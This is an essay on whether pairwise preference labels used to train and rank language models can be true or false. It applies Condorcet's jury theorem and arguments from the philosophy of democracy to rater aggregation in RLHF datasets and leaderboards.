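# Are Pairwise Preference Comparisons Judgments That Can Be True or False?

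## Comparison labels, Condorcet's theorem and truth-aptness

A pairwise preference comparison is a choice between two answers to the same prompt. Companies that build large language models, the systems behind chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude, collect tens of thousands of these choices to train models towards the answers people favour and to rank models against one another. The people who choose are called raters (also "annotators" or "labellers"), and they may be paid contractors, specialists or members of the public. A comparison label is the record of one rater's choice. Developers usually pool many labels because they assume that a crowd of raters is a better guide than any one rater.

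The mathematical case for pooling dates to 1785, when the Marquis de Condorcet, a French mathematician and philosopher, argued that a majority of fairly reliable voters is more reliable than a single voter, provided that the question has a correct answer. Philosophers and political scientists still disagree about which votes meet that condition. The same question arises for comparison labels, because a choice between two chatbot answers can depend on their facts, clarity, length, tone, or all of these at once.

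Suppose a patient taking warfarin, a drug that prevents blood clots, asks a chatbot whether ibuprofen is safe for back pain. One two-line answer is that it isn't, because the combination raises the risk of serious bleeding, and that the patient should ask a pharmacist about paracetamol. The other answer begins with sympathy, has its advice under neat headings, and covers how both drugs work, but it includes a false assurance that ibuprofen is fine with food, which could put the patient in hospital. A rater compares the two and picks the polished one.

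The comparison label doesn't show why this rater chose the polished answer, and what the rater got wrong, if anything, depends on the reason. The rater may have thought the polished answer was more accurate, and so been mistaken about a drug interaction. Or the rater may only have found it more pleasant to read and reported that, in which case the report can be accurate whatever the rater knows about warfarin. Or the rater may have noticed the error and chosen the polished answer anyway because it explained so much more. That rater has no false belief about drugs, and has made a mistake only if there is a fact about how heavily such an error should count against a good explanation.

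Readers do miss errors of this sort. In *People over trust AI-generated medical responses* (2024), participants who did not know where the answers came from rated low-accuracy AI answers about as highly as doctors' answers, and were about as willing to act on them. Experienced judges are harder to fool, but they too can prefer the same answer without agreeing on the facts. *Human vs. artificial intelligence*, a study of advice on medicines, had evaluators at three levels of experience compare physicians' answers with ChatGPT's in 70 cases. All of them preferred the physicians at least 97% of the time, and their agreement on the better answer was nearly perfect (0.943 on Krippendorff's alpha, where 1 is complete agreement and 0 is the level expected by chance). Their agreement on which answers contained factual errors was only 0.486. The expert found errors in 39 of the chatbot's 70 answers,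 and the advanced evaluator found them in 23. Every evaluator found fewer errors in the physicians' answers, so the preference was probably well founded, but it did not rest on a shared view of which answers contained errors.

### From a rater's choice to a trained model

The standard method for training on comparisons is reinforcement learning from human feedback, or RLHF. Lambert's textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025) divides it into three steps. Developers first train a language model to follow instructions. They then collect comparison labels and train a second model, the reward model, to predict which answers people prefer. Finally, they adjust the language model to produce answers that the reward model scores highly.

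*HelpSteer3-Preference* (Wang, Zeng and colleagues, 2025), from the chipmaker NVIDIA, is an unusually well documented example of how comparisons are collected. It describes a public dataset of 40,476 comparisons, to which more than 6,400 raters in 77 countries and regions contributed. For each prompt, two different models from a pool of 17 each produced an answer. Three to five raters then judged each pair independently. They used a scale from −3 (the first answer is much better) to +3 (the second is much better), with no zero, and wrote a sentence or two justifying the score. They could also declare both answers invalid. The instructions encouraged raters to search the internet to check claims and forbade them to consult a language model.

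To pool the labels, the team first discarded any pair that even one rater had called invalid. For each remaining pair, it kept the three labels that lay closest together, averaged them, and rounded the result to a whole number. Suppose five raters gave the warfarin pair −2, −1, −1, +1 and +2, with the blunt answer first. The three closest labels are −2, −1 and −1, which average about −1.3, so the pooled label is −1, meaning that the blunt answer is slightly better. The labels from the two raters who favoured the polished answer are dropped. Pairs whose average rounded to zero stayed in the published data, but the team did not use them to train reward models.

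Wang and colleagues also dropped a pair if even its three closest labels differed by more than two points, reasoning that the task was "overly subjective" or that raters had missed something important. If raters missed something, there was presumably a right choice, whereas an overly subjective task may not have one. The filter removes both kinds of pair because the spread of the labels looks the same in both. As the team acknowledges, the filter also helps explain why the raters' measured agreement is so high (a weighted kappa of 0.89, where 1 is complete agreement).

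Developers next train a reward model. It is usually a copy of the instruction-following model, trained further on the pooled labels until it can give any text a single score, higher for answers that people would probably choose. (A standard formula turns the difference between two scores into the probability that a rater prefers one answer to the other.) The reward model can score millions of answers that no rater has seen, far more than raters could compare themselves. In the final step, the language model generates several answers to a prompt, the reward model scores them, and a learning algorithm changes the language model's parameters so that high-scoring answers become more likely. Some methods, of which direct preference optimization is the best known, omit the reward model and train the language model on the labels themselves.

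By this stage the human choices can be remote. The RLHF stage of *Rufus-Air* (2026), an openly documented language model, used an existing public reward model and prompts from an older comparison dataset. Its developers hired no raters for this stage and ignored the dataset's labels during training. *Ministral 3* (2026) describes a family of small models whose preference stage comes last, after other reinforcement learning, and is meant to fit the models to users' preferences and polish their conversation. The developers remove the model's written reasoning before the reward model scores an answer, so the score depends only on the finished answer, much as a rater's choice does.

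Comparisons are also used to rank models. On Arena, a public website, visitors put a question to two anonymous models and vote for the answer they like better. According to Arena's *Live and Community-Driven LLM Evaluation* (2026), the site lists a model only once its rating has stabilised, which takes at least 1,000 votes. *MedArena* (2026) applies the same design to medicine, with clinicians voting to rank ten models. Most of the clinicians' queries concerned matters such as treatment decisions, case reasoning, documentation and communication with patients, so even their votes often depend on more than whether a statement is true.

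When a program can check an answer, as it can for many problems in mathematics and coding, developers increasingly train on the result of the check instead of raters' preferences. Wang and colleagues observe that human feedback remains important where responses are hard to verify, and give the example of an engaging story. The remaining comparisons therefore come disproportionately from two sorts of question: those without a correct answer, and those whose correct answer is hard to establish. These should be kept distinct, because an answer can be false even when it is hard to check. For example, an assurance about warfarin can be false even though no simple program would catch every false assurance of that kind.

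Even when the question is factual, a labeler can correctly choose the better of two bad answers, so the label does not show that the chosen answer is right. Lambert points out that the chosen answer is often not correct in any absolute sense, only better than the alternative shown, and that both answers may be wrong.

### Condorcet's theorem

Condorcet's jury theorem concerns a group that decides between two options by majority vote. It has the following premises.

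- Exactly one of the two options is correct.
- Each voter picks the correct option with the same probability, called the voter's competence, and this probability is greater than one half.
- The voters are independent, in the sense that one voter's being right makes it neither more nor less likely that another is right.
- Everyone votes sincerely, for the option they themselves judge to be correct.

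Given these premises, the probability that the majority is correct increases with the number of voters (taking odd numbers, to avoid ties) and approaches 1 as the group grows. Modern statements of the theorem often define competence as the probability of a correct vote, which leaves sincerity implicit.

The second half of the conclusion follows from the law of large numbers, by which the share of heads in a long run of coin tosses settles near the coin's probability of heads. Each vote is like a toss of a coin that lands on the correct option with probability *p*, so the share of correct votes settles near *p* as votes accumulate. Since *p* is greater than one half, that share almost always ends up above one half, which makes the majority correct. With a competence of 0.6, the majority errs only if the share falls below 0.5, which is 0.1 less than expected. Among 101 voters, the share typically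 differs from its expected value by about 0.05, so an error requires a deviation roughly twice the usual size. Among 1,001 voters, the typical deviation is about 0.015, so an error requires one more than six times the usual size.

Larger groups do better at every step, not only in the limit, but showing this takes a separate argument. Two voters added to an existing group can change the outcome only if the majority led by a single vote. They correct a wrong majority if both are right, and overturn a correct one if both are wrong. When a group grows from one voter to three, each with a competence of 0.6, the chance that the new voters correct a wrong majority is 0.4 × 0.6 × 0.6 = 0.144, and the chance that they overturn a correct one is 0.6 × 0.4 × 0.4 = 0.096. The difference, 0.048, raises the group's chance of being right from 0.6 to 0.648. The new voters are more likely to correct a wrong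 majority than to overturn a correct one whenever competence exceeds one half.

The probabilities of a correct majority for several group sizes are as follows.

| Competence | 1 voter | 3 voters | 11 voters | 101 voters |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.60 | 0.60 | 0.648 | 0.75 | 0.98 |
| 0.51 | 0.51 | 0.515 | 0.53 | 0.58 |
| 0.40 | 0.40 | 0.352 | 0.25 | 0.02 |

The top row shows why the theorem is famous. If there are enough mediocre judges, their majority vote is very accurate. The gain is much smaller with three to five raters per pair, as in NVIDIA's dataset. If five independent raters are each correct with probability 0.6, their majority is correct with probability of about 0.68.

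The bottom row shows the same theorem for voters who are each more often wrong than right. Every added pair of voters then makes the majority less likely to be correct, so the best group size is one. Suppose that sympathy and neat headings lead six raters in ten to the wrong answer about warfarin. If 101 such raters choose independently, the majority will endorse the dangerous answer about 98% of the time, and the result will look like a considered verdict.

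Competence can stay below one half when raters don't find out that they are usually wrong. Dietrich and Spiekermann, in *Jury Theorems*, mention an argument that such low competence should not last, because voters who discover that they are usually wrong can become usually right by reversing all their judgments. But a rater who compares medical answers all day, and never learns which of them contained errors, has no reason to reverse. Even a rater who is right about most medical pairs may be usually wrong about those in which the mistaken answer is better written, and correction would be useful on those pairs.

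The assumption that people vote sincerely can also fail. Dietrich and Spiekermann describe eleven jurors who all want the right verdict. A juror whose own evidence suggests guilt may reason that a single vote matters only if the other ten split five to five. The evidence would then stand at six to five for guilt, too thin a margin to convict, so the juror votes to acquit. If all eleven have evidence of guilt and reason this way, they acquit the defendant. This reasoning no longer works if jurors care even a little about voting truthfully for its own sake, and raters probably don't engage in it. It is easier to imagine raters guessing what other raters or their employer will say and choosing accordingly. Independence is the most fragile premise, since raters who share a source, a set of guidelines or a taste for polished answers will tend to make the same mistakes.

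### Truth-apt judgments and correct decisions

These difficulties all concern how well voters identify the correct option, so they arise only if there is one. Discussing whether there is one requires some vocabulary.

A sentence, belief or judgment is truth-apt if it can be true or false. "Ibuprofen is safe to take with warfarin" is truth-apt, and it is false. "Ask your pharmacist" is not truth-apt, because an instruction can be wise or foolish but not true or false. Truth-aptness does not depend on whether anyone knows the answer. A claim about the number of fish in the Atlantic this morning is truth-apt, even though nobody will ever check it.

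A rater who clicks on one of two answers performs an act, and acts are neither true nor false. Condorcet's theorem might still apply to comparison labels, because jury theorems require something weaker than truth-aptness. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Jury Theorems* (2021) calls a decision "correctness-apt" if it can be factually correct or incorrect. A belief is correct if its content is true. An action can be correct because of facts about the world, as when a court convicts someone who committed the crime. Desires, values and preferences are also correctness-apt if holding one can ever be correct or incorrect, though *Jury Theorems* acknowledges that this is more controversial than the case of belief. Picking the blunt answer could therefore be correct in the way a conviction is, even if the rater asserts nothing by it.

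Correctness of this kind requires a correctness fact, a fact that makes one option the right choice regardless of how the vote is held or how it comes out. If raters are asked which of two answers about warfarin is more accurate, the correctness fact is pharmacological and was settled before anyone voted. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy also allows for moral and other normative correctness facts, and even for standards that a society has constructed for itself, as long as it did so before the vote.

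The independence requirement does rule out defining the better answer as the one that most of the panel picks. Under that definition, a panel of 101 is never wrong, but neither is a panel of three or a single rater, so adding raters cannot make the result more reliable.

Condorcet's theorem assumes that one option is correct and cannot establish that one is. Its formal statement defines a voter's success as voting for the correct option, so without a correct option, competence is undefined and the majority is neither right nor wrong. The calculation still works if the probability of a correct vote is replaced by the probability of choosing a given option. Lambert prints two short poems about an optimistic goldfish, each by a different chatbot, and asks which is better, in contrast to a question with a clear right answer, such as who is president of the United States. Suppose that each of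 101 raters independently has a probability of 0.6 of choosing the first poem. That poem will win the vote with a probability of about 0.98, by the same calculation that applied to competent jurors. As the number of raters grows, the law of large numbers guarantees that the poem's share of the vote will settle near the share of such people who are disposed to choose it, but not that they are correct to do so.

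A tally of 61 to 40 therefore has several possible explanations. The raters may be competent and the winning answer correct, the raters may be incompetent and the winning answer wrong, or there may be no correct choice and about six people in ten happen to like the winner. Collecting more votes will not show which explanation is right, because the split would persist under all three. Information from outside the tally could, if it established which answer is correct and gave some reason to believe that raters identify the correct answer more often than not.

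This affects how to read claims about pooled comparisons. Arena's *FAQ* says that the more visitors vote, "the more reliable and representative the leaderboard becomes." If "reliable" means statistically stable, this is true of any large sample of independent votes, even if there is no fact about which votes are correct. If it means more likely to identify the model whose answers are actually better, the claim depends on the premises of Condorcet's theorem.

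Coyne (2026), in *Three Models of RLHF Annotation*, distinguishes three roles that developers might intend for raters. Raters may apply the designers' own standards to cases the designers have no time for. They may provide evidence about some matter of fact. Or they may have some authority as representatives of the wider public, and so settle how the system should behave without claiming to have found the correct answer. Coyne thinks "Condorcet-style reasoning" may justify taking the majority's label when raters provide evidence about objective facts. But simply asking people which output they prefer need not involve asking them for evidence of anything.

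It is not easy to tell from existing practice which of these is happening. NVIDIA's raters decide which of two responses is "better" and are encouraged to check the facts, but their work produces a dataset of preferences. Arena calls each choice a vote, then tells visitors which model they "preferred". Dietrich and Spiekermann note that this wording can matter a good deal in a referendum, because asking voters what they prefer suggests a survey of attitudes, while asking what is better suggests a question they could answer wrongly. A comparison label records only the choice. Which of these labels record choices that a correctness fact could make right or wrong?

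## Preferring an answer and judging it better

Whether a fact about which answer is more correct could make a comparison label right or wrong depends partly on what the rater was doing when choosing. The button under each warfarin answer could read "I prefer this one" or "This one is more accurate". Either wording would produce the same data file, with a prompt, two answers and a mark next to the chosen one. But a rater reveals a preference by pressing the first button and makes a claim about warfarin by pressing the second.

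Real rating tasks often use a word such as "better", which could refer to the rater's preference or to a judgment about which answer is better. Legal theorists and philosophers of democracy have argued about the same ambiguity in votes since the 1980s, and much of what they found also applies to raters.

### Limited and sovereign claims

In *Unpacking the Court*, Kornhauser and Sager (1986) asked why appeal courts seat several judges instead of one. They argued that the answer depends on whether judges express preferences or make judgments when they vote.

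Kornhauser and Sager call an expression of preference a limited and sovereign claim. It is limited because it concerns only the speaker's own values and advantage, and sovereign because the speaker has the last word on it. If one diner prefers meat and another prefers fish, neither is wrong, and neither has any reason to reconsider. A judgment is neither limited nor sovereign. "Meat is the healthier food" is a claim that everyone ought to accept if it is right, and believing it doesn't make it right. If one diner believes it and another thinks fish is healthier, at least one of them is mistaken. Both have a reason to check, as two people would if they multiplied 121 by 11 and got different results.

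This suggests testing a comparison label by whether a rater has a reason to look again after learning that a colleague chose the other answer. A rater who pressed "more accurate" does, because the colleague may have noticed the false assurance about taking ibuprofen with food. A rater who pressed "I prefer this one" has a reason only if the disagreement brings new information, an exception Kornhauser and Sager allow. A diner who chose meat partly for its nutritional value might switch to fish on learning the facts, while still wanting the same things from a meal. Similarly, a rater who liked the polished answer because it seemed sound might drop it on hearing about the bleeding risk, since the preference rested on a mistaken belief.

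One objection is that preferences are judgments about oneself, since brainwashing, neurosis or haste can make people wrong about what they want. Kornhauser and Sager reply that these things distort a person's view of their own desires, but that the same person, once free of the distortion, is still the final authority on them. Nobody has that kind of authority over whether their own ankle is broken. On this view, a hurried rater can still click on the answer they would like less on reflection, but asking a hundred other raters would be an odd way to find out which answer this rater prefers.

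A second, opposite objection is that all judgments of value are ultimately preferences, because arguments about value eventually reach a commitment that the person simply has. Kornhauser and Sager find this implausible, but they point out that judgments and preferences would still differ if it were true. People can be wrong about what follows from a starting commitment. Suppose there is no fact about how heavily a dangerous error should count against a clear explanation. If a developer sets a rule that such an error outweighs any amount of clarity, raters who apply the rule to the warfarin pair are making judgments, and those who pick the polished answer have misapplied it.

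Whether an answer is "correct" may depend only on agreed criteria, just as the score in a street basketball game depends on rules that people invented. A spectator asked for the score still gives a judgment rather than a preference.

The same difference applies to groups. A parent who lets three children vote between the cinema and miniature golf wants the outing to reflect what the children want, so it matters that the votes are their own. When three stewards vote on whether one jockey cut off another, the organisers value the votes as a way of finding out what happened on the track. Kornhauser and Sager therefore judge the children's vote by its "authenticity", meaning how well it reflects the voters' preferences, and the stewards' vote by its accuracy. Adding a wise child from next door would make the children's vote less authentic, whereas a competent steward from another racecourse would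 be welcome on the panel.

Raters who express preferences differ somewhat from the children, because they aren't choosing answers for themselves. A contractor who compares answers about warfarin will probably never take the drug. Kornhauser and Sager ask why anyone would want the personal preferences of a handful of judges to settle policy for a whole society, and one could ask the same about the preferences of a few thousand raters.

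In the model of representation, a small group's preferences are measured by "fit", the match between the group's result and the one a larger group would have reached. For example, the producers of an expensive film show two endings to small audiences, hoping that these viewers will react as the national audience would. A developer who collects preferences from raters presumably hopes for a similar match with the AI model's users. The producers could also ask viewers which ending they think the public will prefer. That question calls for a judgment, since a viewer can be wrong about the public, even though the public's preference is itself a matter of taste.

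### Equal rankings and unequal voters

Preferring meat is clearly different from judging it healthier. Preference and judgment are easier to confuse when someone prefers *a* to *b* and the judgment is that *a* is better than *b*. Rabinowicz (2011), in *Democracy*, argues that these are still distinct. Someone can prefer *a* to *b* without any clear view of their relative value, as a rater might prefer one of two poems about a goldfish and have no opinion on which is the better poem. Someone can even think *b* better and still prefer *a*, perhaps because *a* is better for them or because they are irrational. For example, a rater may recognise that the blunt answer about warfarin is better and still prefer the polished one. If that rater presses "I prefer this one" under the polished answer, the label is honest, but anyone who reads it as the rater's view of which answer is better will get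 that view backwards.

Rabinowicz accepts that judgments of betterness often accompany preferences and that preferences often rest on them. But he argues that preferences and judgments call for different methods of pooling even when the rankings are identical, so the difference would matter in practice to a developer.

Suppose 100 raters compare the two answers, with ties allowed. Thirty rank the blunt answer higher and 70 rank the two equally. If these are preferences, the group should favour the blunt answer, because doing so satisfies 30 people and frustrates nobody. This is an instance of the Pareto condition, under which the group should rank *a* above *b* if everyone ranks *a* at least as highly as *b* and some rank it higher. If the rankings are judgments, the condition is no longer appealing, because the 70 who think neither answer is better disagree with the 30. A fair summary of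 the group's opinion would be that the answers are equally good.

Rabinowicz shows that this holds for the family of methods that choose the group ranking with the smallest average distance from the individual rankings. Let *k* be the distance between "the blunt answer is better" and "the two are equal". The ranking that puts the blunt answer first is at distance 0 from 30 raters and *k* from the other 70, an average of 0.7*k*. The equal ranking is at distance *k* from the 30 and 0 from the 70, an average of 0.3*k*, so it wins. This is true on any measure of distance, since *k* is always positive. With three or more options, the equal ranking does not always win, because other options can be ranked between the two. Rabinowicz concludes that minimizing distance suits judgments but is inappropriate for preferences.

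He draws the same contrast for the practice of ignoring voters who rank everything equally. This is harmless when rankings express preferences, because no outcome would disappoint those voters, but when rankings express judgments, it excludes people who have reached a verdict.

Comparison datasets often don't let raters say that two answers are equally good. The scale in NVIDIA's dataset had no zero, so a rater who thought this had to favour one answer, and the team did not train reward models on pairs whose pooled score rounded to zero. Leaving out those pairs loses little if the labels record preferences, but if they record judgments, it removes the pairs for which "equally good" may be the correct answer.

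Rabinowicz makes one exception, which he credits to the philosopher Gustaf Arrhenius. If a group only has to pick one best option rather than rank them all, Pareto-style reasoning works for judgments too. In the example, all 100 raters agree that no answer is better than the blunt one, and only 70 say the same of the polished one. The distinction therefore matters less to a developer who only wants a winner from each pair than to one who wants to know whether the winner is better.

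Preferences and judgments also differ in whose votes should count for more. Mulligan, in *Social Choice or Collective Decision-making*, compares friends choosing a restaurant with doctors choosing a treatment. The friends should treat each other fairly, and it would make no sense to assign each of them a probability of preferring the correct restaurant. The doctors all want to save the patient, and each has some chance of choosing the right treatment, say 70% for each of two junior doctors and 85% for a specialist.

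Suppose two junior doctors, each right 70% of the time, and a specialist who is right 85% of the time vote on a diagnosis. If their errors are independent, the best rule weights each vote by log(*p*/(1 − *p*)), where *p* is the doctor's probability of being right. Each junior's vote then gets a weight of about 0.85 and the specialist's 1.73, so the group should follow the specialist even when both juniors disagree. This makes the group right 85% of the time, compared with 84.7% under a simple majority vote. The juniors have no grounds to complain about being outweighed, but a group of friends would if they always ate where the best-informed diner wanted to eat. A developer who gives expert raters extra weight because they are more often right is therefore treating their labels as judgments.

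### Votes as statements and votes as choices

Few ballots tell voters whether to record a preference or a judgment, so philosophers of democracy argue about how to read them. Joshua Cohen's essay *An Epistemic Conception of Democracy* (1986) gives the standard account of how votes can be read as judgments. Schwartzberg (2015), in *Epistemic Democracy and its Challenges*, quotes its three elements. The first is an independent standard of correct decisions, such as an account of justice or the common good that does not depend on current consensus or the outcome of votes. The second is a "cognitive account of voting", on which votes express beliefs about which policies are correct by that standard, not personal preferences. The third is that people adjust their beliefs as they decide, partly because others' beliefs are evidence about the correct answer.

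A click on "more accurate" can satisfy the first two elements, since pharmacology provides the standard and a sincere rater expresses a belief about it. The third is usually missing because raters such as NVIDIA's judge each pair independently. Their independence meets an assumption of Condorcet's theorem, but it also means a rater who missed the false assurance never learns that others noticed it. A click on "I prefer this one" fails the second element because it need not express a belief about either answer.

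Cohen's first element concerns whether there is anything for voters to be right about, and the second concerns what voters are doing, so one can hold without the other. Schwartzberg doubts that most political questions have correct answers, but she wants to keep the idea that citizens vote on their judgments, and she sketches a theory of "judgment democracy" that requires no independent standard. Raters could likewise compare two poems carefully, each convinced that one is better, even though no fact settles which is. Their labels would then express judgments, but Condorcet's theorem would still not apply.

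David Estlund defends a stronger claim, that votes in a democracy have to count as statements. In his doctoral thesis, *The Theoretical Interpretation of Voting* (1986), he considers six ways of understanding "preference" and argues that none of them can serve as an interpretation of democratic voting, but that votes can be interpreted as statements about the common interest. He returned to the subject in *Democracy without preference* (1990).

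One of Estlund's arguments concerns the philosopher Richard Wollheim's puzzle about democrats in the minority. A committed democrat votes against a policy, loses, and then thinks the policy should go ahead because the majority chose it. That person now seems to believe both that the policy should be adopted and that it should not. If the vote was a statement about the common interest, the loser can accept the result as a correction and give up the earlier view. Estlund recognises the risk that this solution makes the minority appear simply to defer to the majority.

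Suppose a company that collects preference labels marks raters down whenever they disagree with the majority. This policy has a rationale if the labels are judgments and most raters are competent, because disagreement is then some evidence of error. But if the labels are preferences, the company is penalising people for having unusual tastes.

However, Estlund's conclusion does not show what raters mean by their clicks. He presents his interpretation as a theory of what votes must be if anyone is to praise or criticise democracy, and he distinguishes it from an empirical account of how people vote. A developer who wants to know whether 61 votes out of 101 are evidence about warfarin needs the empirical account.

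Horn (2025), in *Before and After Epistemic Democracy*, takes the opposite view, that votes are choices and not claims to truth. He accepts the mathematics of jury theorems but objects that the question on a ballot is nearly always which option the voter would prefer, so a theorem about external truths would be relevant only if the question were different. A ballot could include the question of which candidate is most likely to produce the greatest total well-being over the next four years, but this would look strange, and Horn expects that many voters would answer as if asked whom they want to win. They may want a candidate to win for reasons unrelated to general well-being, or even because they expect the candidate to harm some group. On Horn's account, a vote is correct if the voter follows the rules and the vote accurately reflects their attitude at the time.

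By that measure, a click on "I prefer this one" is correct whenever it is sincere and the rater hits the right button. But raters may not always be sincere. Elster (1986) argued that the preferences people choose to express may be a poor guide to what they really prefer. A rater might click on the more serious-looking answer because it seems more respectable.

Horn's argument leads to a different conclusion about the "more accurate" button. He contrasts voters with jurors, whose job is to settle facts such as whether the defendant committed the crime. A rater who compares the accuracy of two answers has a job very similar to a juror's. So Horn and Estlund could agree about both buttons, even though they disagree about elections.

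Horn's case is weaker as a guide to what raters have in mind. If voters asked about well-being can instead answer whom they want, raters asked which answer is more accurate can instead pick the one they like more, and raters asked which they prefer can pick the one they judge better. Horn also thinks majorities should get what they ask for, whatever the basis of their votes, because equal citizens are governing themselves. That reason doesn't apply to contractors hired to compare chatbot answers, who are not governing themselves.

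Sorting labels by whether the rater was selfish would not separate preferences from judgments that an answer is better. Estlund (1993), in *Who's Afraid of Deliberative Democracy?*, points out that people who pursue only their own ends may have the good of others among those ends. Likewise, a rater may prefer the blunt answer out of concern for patients without claiming that it is better.

A single vote can also combine a judgment with a preference. Kendall and Matsusaka (2025) model real votes as having two components. One concerns the common good, on which all voters would agree if they had full information, and the other reflects differences that information would not remove. For example, everyone would agree that it is better to protect citizens from crime, but people with different information disagree about which policy does so. Kendall and Matsusaka separate the components by studying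 how votes move together across many issues. Comparison labels plausibly combine the same two components, and a click on "better" records only the net result. Fully informed raters would agree that the false assurance about ibuprofen counts against the polished answer, but some would still enjoy its sympathetic opening more than others would.

### The grammar of "better"

One argument seems to avoid these questions about the rater's state of mind. "The blunt answer is better" is a declarative sentence, just like "The blunt answer is shorter". People can deny it, doubt it, put "if" in front of it, or say that it is true. It therefore seems capable of being true or false, and if it is, Condorcet's theorem would seem to apply to anyone who votes on it.

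Expressivists reject the first step. They hold that some declarative sentences express attitudes rather than describe anything. On this view, "Stealing is wrong" has the grammar of a description but expresses disapproval of stealing, much as a boo would. In *Comrades against Quietism*, a reply to the philosopher Simon Blackburn, Wright (1998) describes Blackburn's idea that the "propositional surface" of moral language may mask what is really going on in it. If the same is true of "better", a rater who calls an answer better may only be expressing a preference in more impressive language. Expressivism is much less plausible for "more accurate" when raters disagree about whether two drugs are safe together.

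Wright himself favours minimalism, on which a sentence needs no deep, hidden property to be truth-apt, that is, capable of being true or false. In *Minimalism, Deflationism, Pragmatism, Pluralism* (2001), he holds that a few basic principles characterise the concept of truth, such as the principle that "Snow is white" is true just in case snow is white. He thinks a sentence is truth-apt if it has "surface assertoric content", which roughly means that it works as an assertion in a practice with standards for asserting it. "The blunt answer is better" seems to qualify, since raters can give reasons for it and others can criticise those reasons. So does "I prefer this one", which is true if the rater does prefer it.

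Frank Jackson, Graham Oppy and Michael Smith replied in *Minimalism and truth aptness* (1994) that truth-aptness is not minimal, whether or not truth is. A sentence is truth-apt only if people can use it to state what they believe, and a state of mind has to meet substantive conditions to count as a belief. Beliefs respond to evidence, for instance, and combine with desires to guide action, and we can't tell from a sentence's grammar alone whether the state behind it does either. This suggests checking how raters respond to new evidence. If they keep calling the polished answer better after they learn about the bleeding risk, and can't say what outweighs it, that is some reason to suspect that they are expressing a liking rather than a belief.

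The theory of judgment aggregation uses a similar shortcut in formal terms. Kenneth Arrow proved in 1951 that no method of combining people's rankings of three or more options into a group ranking can satisfy a short list of plausible conditions. In *Arrow's Theorem in Judgment Aggregation* (2007), Franz Dietrich and Christian List encoded each ranking as a set of propositions and derived Arrow's result from a theorem about combining judgments. Someone who ranks A above B and B above C accepts "A is better than B", "B is better than C" and "A is better than C", and the rules of logic exclude any circular set. Grossi describes the encoded preferences as formulae with truth values attached.

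Rabinowicz denies that preferences are judgments, and this encoding doesn't show otherwise. It turns a person's preference for *a* over *b* into the claim that, from that person's perspective, *a* is at least as good as *b*. If "from that person's perspective" means "according to that person", the encoding assumes that everyone who has a preference also makes a matching value judgment, which Rabinowicz denies. Grossi shows that one can also treat the aggregation of judgments as a special case of the aggregation of preferences. Since the translation works in both directions, we can't use it to tell which attitude a rater had. Impossibility proofs of this kind also depend on whether sets of propositions are consistent, not on whether any of the propositions is true, whereas Condorcet's theorem does depend on truth.

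### One standard for all voters

Even if Wright is right and every comparison label corresponds to a truth-apt sentence, it does not follow that Condorcet's theorem applies. The theorem concerns each voter's probability of choosing the correct option, and the same option must be correct for every voter.

Raters who press a button labeled "I prefer this one" have no common standard for judging the answers. If 100 sincere raters split 60 to 40, all 100 may have told the truth without contradicting one another, because each reports only their own preference. Rabinowicz mentions a similar interpretation of elections, in which each voter answers the question "Is this proposal good for you?" Each answer is true or false of the voter who gives it.

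Estlund identified the same problem in Rousseau's account of factions. Rousseau thought that citizens voting on a law should say whether it serves the whole community, and he complained that members of a faction instead say whether it serves their faction. In *Democratic Theory and the Public Interest* (1989), an exchange with Jeremy Waldron, Bernard Grofman and Scott Feld, Estlund explains why a choice between two outcomes does not reveal which question a voter has answered. He writes that an outcome S is not a judgment, whereas "S is in the common interest" is one. When voters address different issues, "there is no pooling of wisdom", however competent each voter is.

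The word "better" can divide raters in this way without anyone noticing. Suppose 100 raters compare the warfarin answers. Forty take "better" to mean more accurate, sixty take it to mean easier to follow, and each is 90% likely to be right by their own standard. The blunt answer is more accurate and the polished one is easier to follow. On average, the blunt answer gets 36 votes from the first group and six from the second, so it loses by 42 to 58. About 90 of the 100 raters have made a true judgment, but the panel has endorsed the dangerous answer because more raters were judging readability than accuracy. If the developer hires more raters and the mix stays the same, the polished answer becomes more certain to win.

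One remedy is to fix the standard before anyone votes. Mulligan imagines a city divided over whether to spend $10 million renovating its libraries or founding a ballet company. There seems to be no correct answer until an alderman suggests choosing whichever project would make the city happier. If the residents accept that goal, their answers can be right or wrong. *Voting in Search of the Public Good* takes the same approach to jury theorems by defining the better of two policies as the one that will better promote the public good. Given that definition, a version of Condorcet's theorem can apply to votes on policy, even if voters are on average only slightly more reliable than chance. A developer could similarly tell raters that the better medical answer is the one less likely to harm a patient who follows it.

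Mulligan thinks that even a very thin shared goal is enough, such as everyone's wish for a just policy on climate change. That seems too optimistic for raters, because two raters who both want to choose the better answer may mean different things by "better", in which case both can be right. Their clicks would look the same if they shared a standard and disagreed about which answer meets it, in which case one of them would be wrong.

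"More accurate" is a much safer instruction, but it can hide the same difference. Suppose the blunt answer also gave the wrong decade for warfarin's approval, misspelled its inventor's name and misstated the price of paracetamol. A rater who counts errors would call the polished answer more accurate because it contains only one, while a rater who considers what each error could do to the patient would choose the blunt answer.

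## What could make one answer correctly better than another

Even if every rater understands the question in the same way and honestly judges which answer is better, Condorcet's theorem applies only if there is a fact about which answer is better. For the warfarin answers, that fact can come from pharmacology. For other pairs, it might concern a community's customs, the public's preferences or the individual rater's needs, and for some pairs there may be no such fact.

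### From drug doses to tone of voice

The easiest case is a difference in factual accuracy. Suppose a user asks how much paracetamol a healthy adult can take in a day, and one answer gives the usual limit of 4 grams while the other gives 8. If two raters disagree about which figure is right, at least one of them has made a mistake. Wright's *Alethic Pluralism, Deflationism, and Faultless Disagreement* (2021) gives a similar example of two diners who agree to leave a 12% tip but calculate different amounts.

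The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy distinguishes logical, empirical and normative facts. Whether an argument is valid depends on logical facts. A forecast of the average global temperature in 2100 depends on empirical facts too, and a decision to spend more on health care depends on all three. Chatbot users ask questions of every kind, and may want help with a proof, a drug dose, or deciding whether to report a friend who cheated in an exam.

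The comparison is harder when both answers are wrong. Parliaments have the same problem when the best policy never reaches a vote. *The metaethical dilemma of epistemic democracy* (Schamberger, 2021) quotes a solution from *An epistemic theory of democracy* (Goodin and Spiekermann, 2018), which is to count the best available option as correct. But ranking two wrong answers requires some measure of how wrong each is. If one answer gives the daily limit for paracetamol as 3 grams and the other gives 4.5, the second is closer to the usual adult limit of 4 grams, but the first is safer.

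The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy handles such cases with a value function, *V*(*a*, *s*), which gives a number for how good it is to choose option *a* when the facts are *s*. A court can use one to treat a false conviction as worse than a false acquittal, and a developer could use one to treat an overdose as worse than an untreated headache. The 3-gram answer is then better partly because of pharmacology and partly because of a fact, or a decision by the developer, about how much each kind of error matters.

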